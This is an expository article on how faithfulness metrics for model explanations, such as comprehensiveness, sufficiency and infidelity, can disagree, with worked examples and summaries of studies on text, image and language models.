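Suppose a classifier gives the review "superb and never dull" a 0.90 probability of being positive. One explanation picks out "superb" and another picks out "never". An experimenter tests each of these two words, first by removing it from the review and then by keeping only that word.

| Word | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
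|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "never" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Two faithfulness tests can disagree even when both measurements are correct. Consider the review "superb and never dull". Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence falls when a word is removed, and a large fall is good. "Never" is the better explanation on this test, because removing it leaves "superb and dull". Sufficiency measures how much confidence falls when only that word is kept, and a small fall is good. "Superb" is better on this test, because it is nearly enough for the prediction by itself.

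The tests disagree here because the words interact. Suppose instead that each word $j$ added a fixed amount $w_j$ to the score, whatever the other words were. For a set of words $R$, the two scores would then be

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = \sum_{j \in R} w_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency}(R) = \sum_{j \notin R} w_j.$$

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency always sum to the same total, so a higher comprehensiveness would mean a lower sufficiency. Since lower sufficiency is better, both tests would rank every pair of explanations in the same order.

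Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions that researchers make, often without stating them, when they test faithfulness. The first is that different parts of the input contribute independently to the model's reasoning. The second is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The third is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. They connect Jain and Wallace's altered attention with the third assumption and Wiegreffe and Pinter's retrained models with the second, so the two teams were partly testing different things.

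### Comparisons, assessment rule and aggregation

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) call two tests rank-non-equivalent if they can produce a reversal like the one above, ranking some pair of explanations in opposite orders for at least one model score and input. A tie in one of the tests is not enough.

To locate the source of a reversal, they divide a test into three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs $x'$ that the experimenter sets beside the original input $x$. The assessment rule $\ell$ defines which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments into one number:

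$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big],$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $s$ is the model's score, and $\nu$ is the distribution from which the experimenter draws each comparison $\omega$.

Comprehensiveness makes a single comparison, between the original input and the input without the chosen words, and its score is $s(x) - s(x')$. Sufficiency compares the original with the chosen words alone and gives a better score when $s(x')$ is high. The area over the perturbation curve uses the same difference as comprehensiveness but averages it over several removals. For infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, the experimenter makes random changes to the input, uses the attribution scores to predict each change in $s$, and averages the squared errors. Shanklin and colleagues fit eight tests into this scheme. ROAR falls outside it because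 it retrains the model.

A simple example proves that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all contradict one another. It uses a model that has four input features and scores 20 on the full input. Each explanation gives every feature an attribution score, and the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests use the explanation's top two features.

| Attribution scores | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
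|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one test. The first gives the exact effect of removing each feature separately, so its infidelity is zero, but it ranks last on the other two tests. Removing the first feature lowers the score by 12 points, yet keeping only the first two features gives a score of just 1.

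### Changing only the score

Shanklin and colleagues hold the score $s$ fixed. That is reasonable for a classifier, where $s$ is usually the probability or logit of the predicted label. Researchers disagree about what $s$ should be for a translation, so it is a fourth choice.

Suppose a model's original output is "we want to make this material accessible to everyone ." Two explanations, X and Y, rank different source words first. Deleting X's top word makes the model add "so" at the front, and deleting Y's top word makes it write "available" instead of "accessible". The experimenter scores both new outputs against the original.

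| Explanation | Fall in preservation rate | Fall in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100 points | 10.7 points |
| Y | 10 points | 34.2 points |

Deleting X's word does more damage as measured by preservation rate, but deleting Y's word does more as measured by BLEU, even though the comparisons, the assessment rule and the aggregation are the same. With teacher forcing, each deletion might change just one token in ten, and X and Y would then tie on preservation rate.

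More closely related scores can also reverse a ranking. Probability and log-probability always agree about a single removal, but they can disagree about an average. Suppose one explanation's removals lower the output's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 in each of two sentences. A second explanation's removals leave it at 0.9 in the first sentence and lower it from 0.9 to 0.2 in the second. The first explanation has the larger average fall in probability (0.40 against 0.35), but the second has the larger average fall in log-probability (0.75 against 0.59).

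Probability and log-probability scores may agree well in practice. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) altered the reasoning that language models write before they answer and measured the effect on the output in three ways. Changes in probability and in log-probability ranked the outputs almost identically, with Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 1.00. The lowest Pearson correlation between any two of the three measures was 0.67. These results support treating probability and log-probability as near substitutes, but they don't extend to BLEU and preservation rate, which have much less in common.

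### Reliability tests on image explanations

Constructed examples prove that reversals are possible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested whether they happen with real models, applying methods that psychologists use to check psychological tests. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes and used four attribution methods to explain its decisions on 10,000 images. As a control, they added an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using the network.

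One study of image classifiers compared methods that rank pixels by importance. It replaced pixels one after another and tracked the probability of the predicted class. In the first test, the most important pixels were replaced first, and a method did well if the probability fell quickly. In the second, the least important were replaced first, and a method did well if the probability fell slowly. The two tests gave opposite rankings. When pixels were set to the average colour, gradient × input ranked highest in the first test and lowest in the second, where an edge detector ranked highest. An edge detector gives low importance to flat patches of colour, and replacing those removes little information. Using random colours instead of the average put a different method at the top of the first test.

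They also checked whether a metric ranked the methods consistently from image to image, using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between rankings and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, while researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. An average over a test set is therefore a poor guide to which method will best explain the next image. It doesn't follow that the metric is faulty, because one method may really be better for some images and another for others. Tomsett and colleagues used a single network and dataset, and they presented their results as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable.

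### Metrics for text

In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) found that two metrics gave opposite rankings of four explanations for a classifier's verdict on the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". When measured by sufficiency, the explanation produced by deleting each word in turn was the best and LIME's was the worst. LIME's was the best and deletion's the worst when measured by the share of words that must be removed before the label changes.

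The study compared the metrics by diagnosticity, its term for how often a metric scored a real explanation above random numbers. It used 8,000 pairs of explanations for each combination of model and dataset. The table shows averages over three datasets for BERT and for a simpler convolutional network.

| Metric | Model output used | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Probability | 76.7% | 75.5% |
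| Sufficiency | Probability | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity (does probability rise with importance as words are added?) | Probability | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation of importance with the effect of removal | Probability | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words removed before the label changes | Label | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Does removing the top word change the label? | Label | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The last figure looks far worse than guessing because most of the failures are ties. Removing one word rarely changes the label, so the real and random explanations usually get the same score, and a tie counts against the metric. The score is insensitive to such small changes, much as it was when Serrano and Smith removed single attention weights.

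Telling a real explanation from random numbers is also easier than ranking two real ones, which is what researchers normally want a metric to do. Zhao and Aletras measured much lower diagnosticity on other datasets. They found that it varied more between tasks than between attribution methods, and that different metrics still ranked different attribution methods best.

### Recent results, including attention in language models

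Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested attention and gradients on seven language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They then calculated a win rate, the share of 50 random selections of the same size that preserved less of the prediction than the explanation's selection did, and counted at least 55% as positive evidence.

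For attention, switching from deletion to replacement moved the result across that threshold in 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gap was for a Llama 3.2 model on e-SNLI, an inference dataset, where attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. Gradients had 83.7% and 83.4%, so the choice of method reversed which of the two scored higher. For a Qwen model on the same data, attention scored about 77% with both methods. The Llama result is an extreme case, since the median gap on short texts was 1.7 percentage points. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate.

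Other recent studies find partial agreement between metrics. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 explanation methods and 17 metrics to four models that read documents from their text, layout and images. Several of the faithfulness metrics agreed moderately or strongly, but infidelity and monotonicity were unreliable. Chan and colleagues had found monotonicity to be one of the better metrics, so a metric that works well on some models may not work well on others. The most faithful method overall was occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records the effect, but this result is partly circular because many of the tests do much the same.

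*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two pass-or-fail metrics for explanations written in ordinary language. On commonsense questions, the two metrics gave different results for about 48% of the explanations, averaged over four models, which is close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns each explanation into a predictor and tests it on new data. For a given model and dataset, its rankings of methods correlated at only 0.45 with one established faithfulness metric and 0.43 with infidelity. The study also measures how well any additive explanation could fit the model. This distinguishes cases where the explanation is poor from cases where the model's features interact too much to be described by one score each. In the review above, for example, no set of word scores could capture how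 "never" changes the effect of "dull".

### Is the disagreement measurement error?

If the metrics are all imperfect measurements of one property, researchers should find the errors and reduce them. Tomsett and colleagues argue that a metric must be reliable to be valid, though a reliable metric may still measure the wrong thing. Saifullah and colleagues tried to reduce one source of error, the values that stand in for missing features. They replaced a random 10% to 80% of the features with each candidate value and measured how well the model then performed.

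Random baselines can also expose misleadingly high scores. Basu and Chakraborty compared raw comprehensiveness with win rate (the share of random selections that an explanation beats) on 120 tests of written reasoning. The two measures led to different verdicts in 44% of cases, and in nearly all of those only the raw score was favourable. In one case, comprehensiveness was 0.86 because removing almost anything damaged the output, and the explanation beat only 20% of random selections.

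To check whether a metric is valid, researchers need cases where the right explanation is known. Chan and colleagues suggested using simple models such as linear regression, whose workings are visible. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) instead edits language models so that the experimenter has reason to regard one of two written explanations as more faithful.

Shanklin and colleagues object that measurement error presupposes a fixed quantity to measure. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency define different quantities, so measuring both more accurately would not change the opening example. They allow that some choices, such as what to put in place of a removed feature, may be sources of error in some settings. Such error could explain the gap between deletion and replacement, but not the gap between removing "never" and keeping only "superb".

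### Is faithfulness an incomplete idea?

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". The paper studies FRESH and similar systems, in which the classifier sees only the selected words. Researchers therefore usually accept those words as a faithful explanation, although the selection itself can reveal the label.

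To test whether classifiers could use the positions of the selected words, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a network on only those positions. On film reviews, it correctly predicted one system's decisions 69% of the time and FRESH's 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. This doesn't prove that the classifiers used the positions, but the usual definition of faithfulness wouldn't rule it out. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed that an explanation should also be accurate as people will understand it.

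Shanklin and colleagues extend the argument to the tests. Highlighting a word can mean that the prediction depended on it or that the word was enough to produce the prediction, and attention weights are ambiguous in the same way. A row of weights is, by definition, a correct description of how the model averaged its source vectors. But a reader who takes it to mean that "accessible" would have changed without "verfügbar" needs a test of dependence, with a score that registers a change in "accessible".

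On this view, the purpose of an explanation should decide the test, but it may not decide everything. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices in which US lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved profile and dividing the difference in risk score among the factors. Applicants need to know where they fell short, so the purpose of the notices favours a profile close to the approval threshold.

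It doesn't settle what to do when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Splitting the joint effect equally gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

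A developer could also abuse this freedom by choosing whichever test gives the best result. Shanklin and colleagues answer that developers must justify their choices as well as report them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) offers a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind attribution scores, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. A checklist makes the choices visible, but developers can still make them after seeing the results.

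Letting an explanation's purpose decide the test could also make plausibility a criterion again, because a developer might test only whether the explanation helps people. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against this in their earlier paper, using an imagined system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the answers, although every explanation would be false. Developers can manage this risk by using the purpose only to choose which claim to test, then checking that claim against the model's behaviour.

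### Reporting several metrics

Tomsett and colleagues advise developers of explanation methods to use several metrics and look for the causes of any inconsistency. Sun likewise concludes that no single metric is enough for all tasks. Following this advice is easy and makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result.

When metrics conflict, readers can't tell from the scores which explanation to use. Following the majority helps little if those metrics share a fault. For example, five tests that all delete words may agree because deletion damages the text in the same way each time. Averaging comprehensiveness and sufficiency would also hide the fact that "superb" is enough for the prediction but hardly necessary.

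Basu and Chakraborty reply that the size of a disagreement is informative. They recommend reporting results for both deletion and replacement, and treating the gap as a measure of uncertainty. They also suggest treating the two results as bounds, but another kind of replacement could give a result outside them. In four examples where gradients had picked words like "a" over obvious sentiment words, deletion and replacement both gave a win rate of 0%. However, the sample is small, and the researchers chose the examples by what a person would expect to matter.

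### Training models for the test

Madsen and colleagues would change the model instead of the metric. They define an attribution as faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training prepared it for those interventions. Steerling-8B, which was trained on masked text, is meant to meet the second condition.

Basu and Chakraborty object to a related method, F-Fidelity, which fine-tunes a model on altered inputs before testing it. They argue that the result describes how the model would behave if it understood such inputs, whereas an auditor needs to know about the model in use. Their objection doesn't apply to Steerling-8B, because its users run the same model that the researchers tested. However, Jacovi and Goldberg warn that models claimed to be interpretable by design, as Steerling-8B is, still need testing.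 Some researchers once made the same claim about attention.

Training on masked reviews also doesn't make comprehensiveness and sufficiency agree. If the classifier in the opening example had been trained this way, all four probabilities would come from a familiar kind of input, but different words would still score best on the two tests. The effects of removing individual words wouldn't necessarily add up either. Removing "superb" lowers the probability by 0.10 and removing "never" lowers it by 0.60, but removing both, which leaves "and dull", might lower it by 0.85 rather than 0.70. Madsen and colleagues limit their guarantee to specified questions about the model, so anyone who needs the joint effect of two words has to mask both and measure it.
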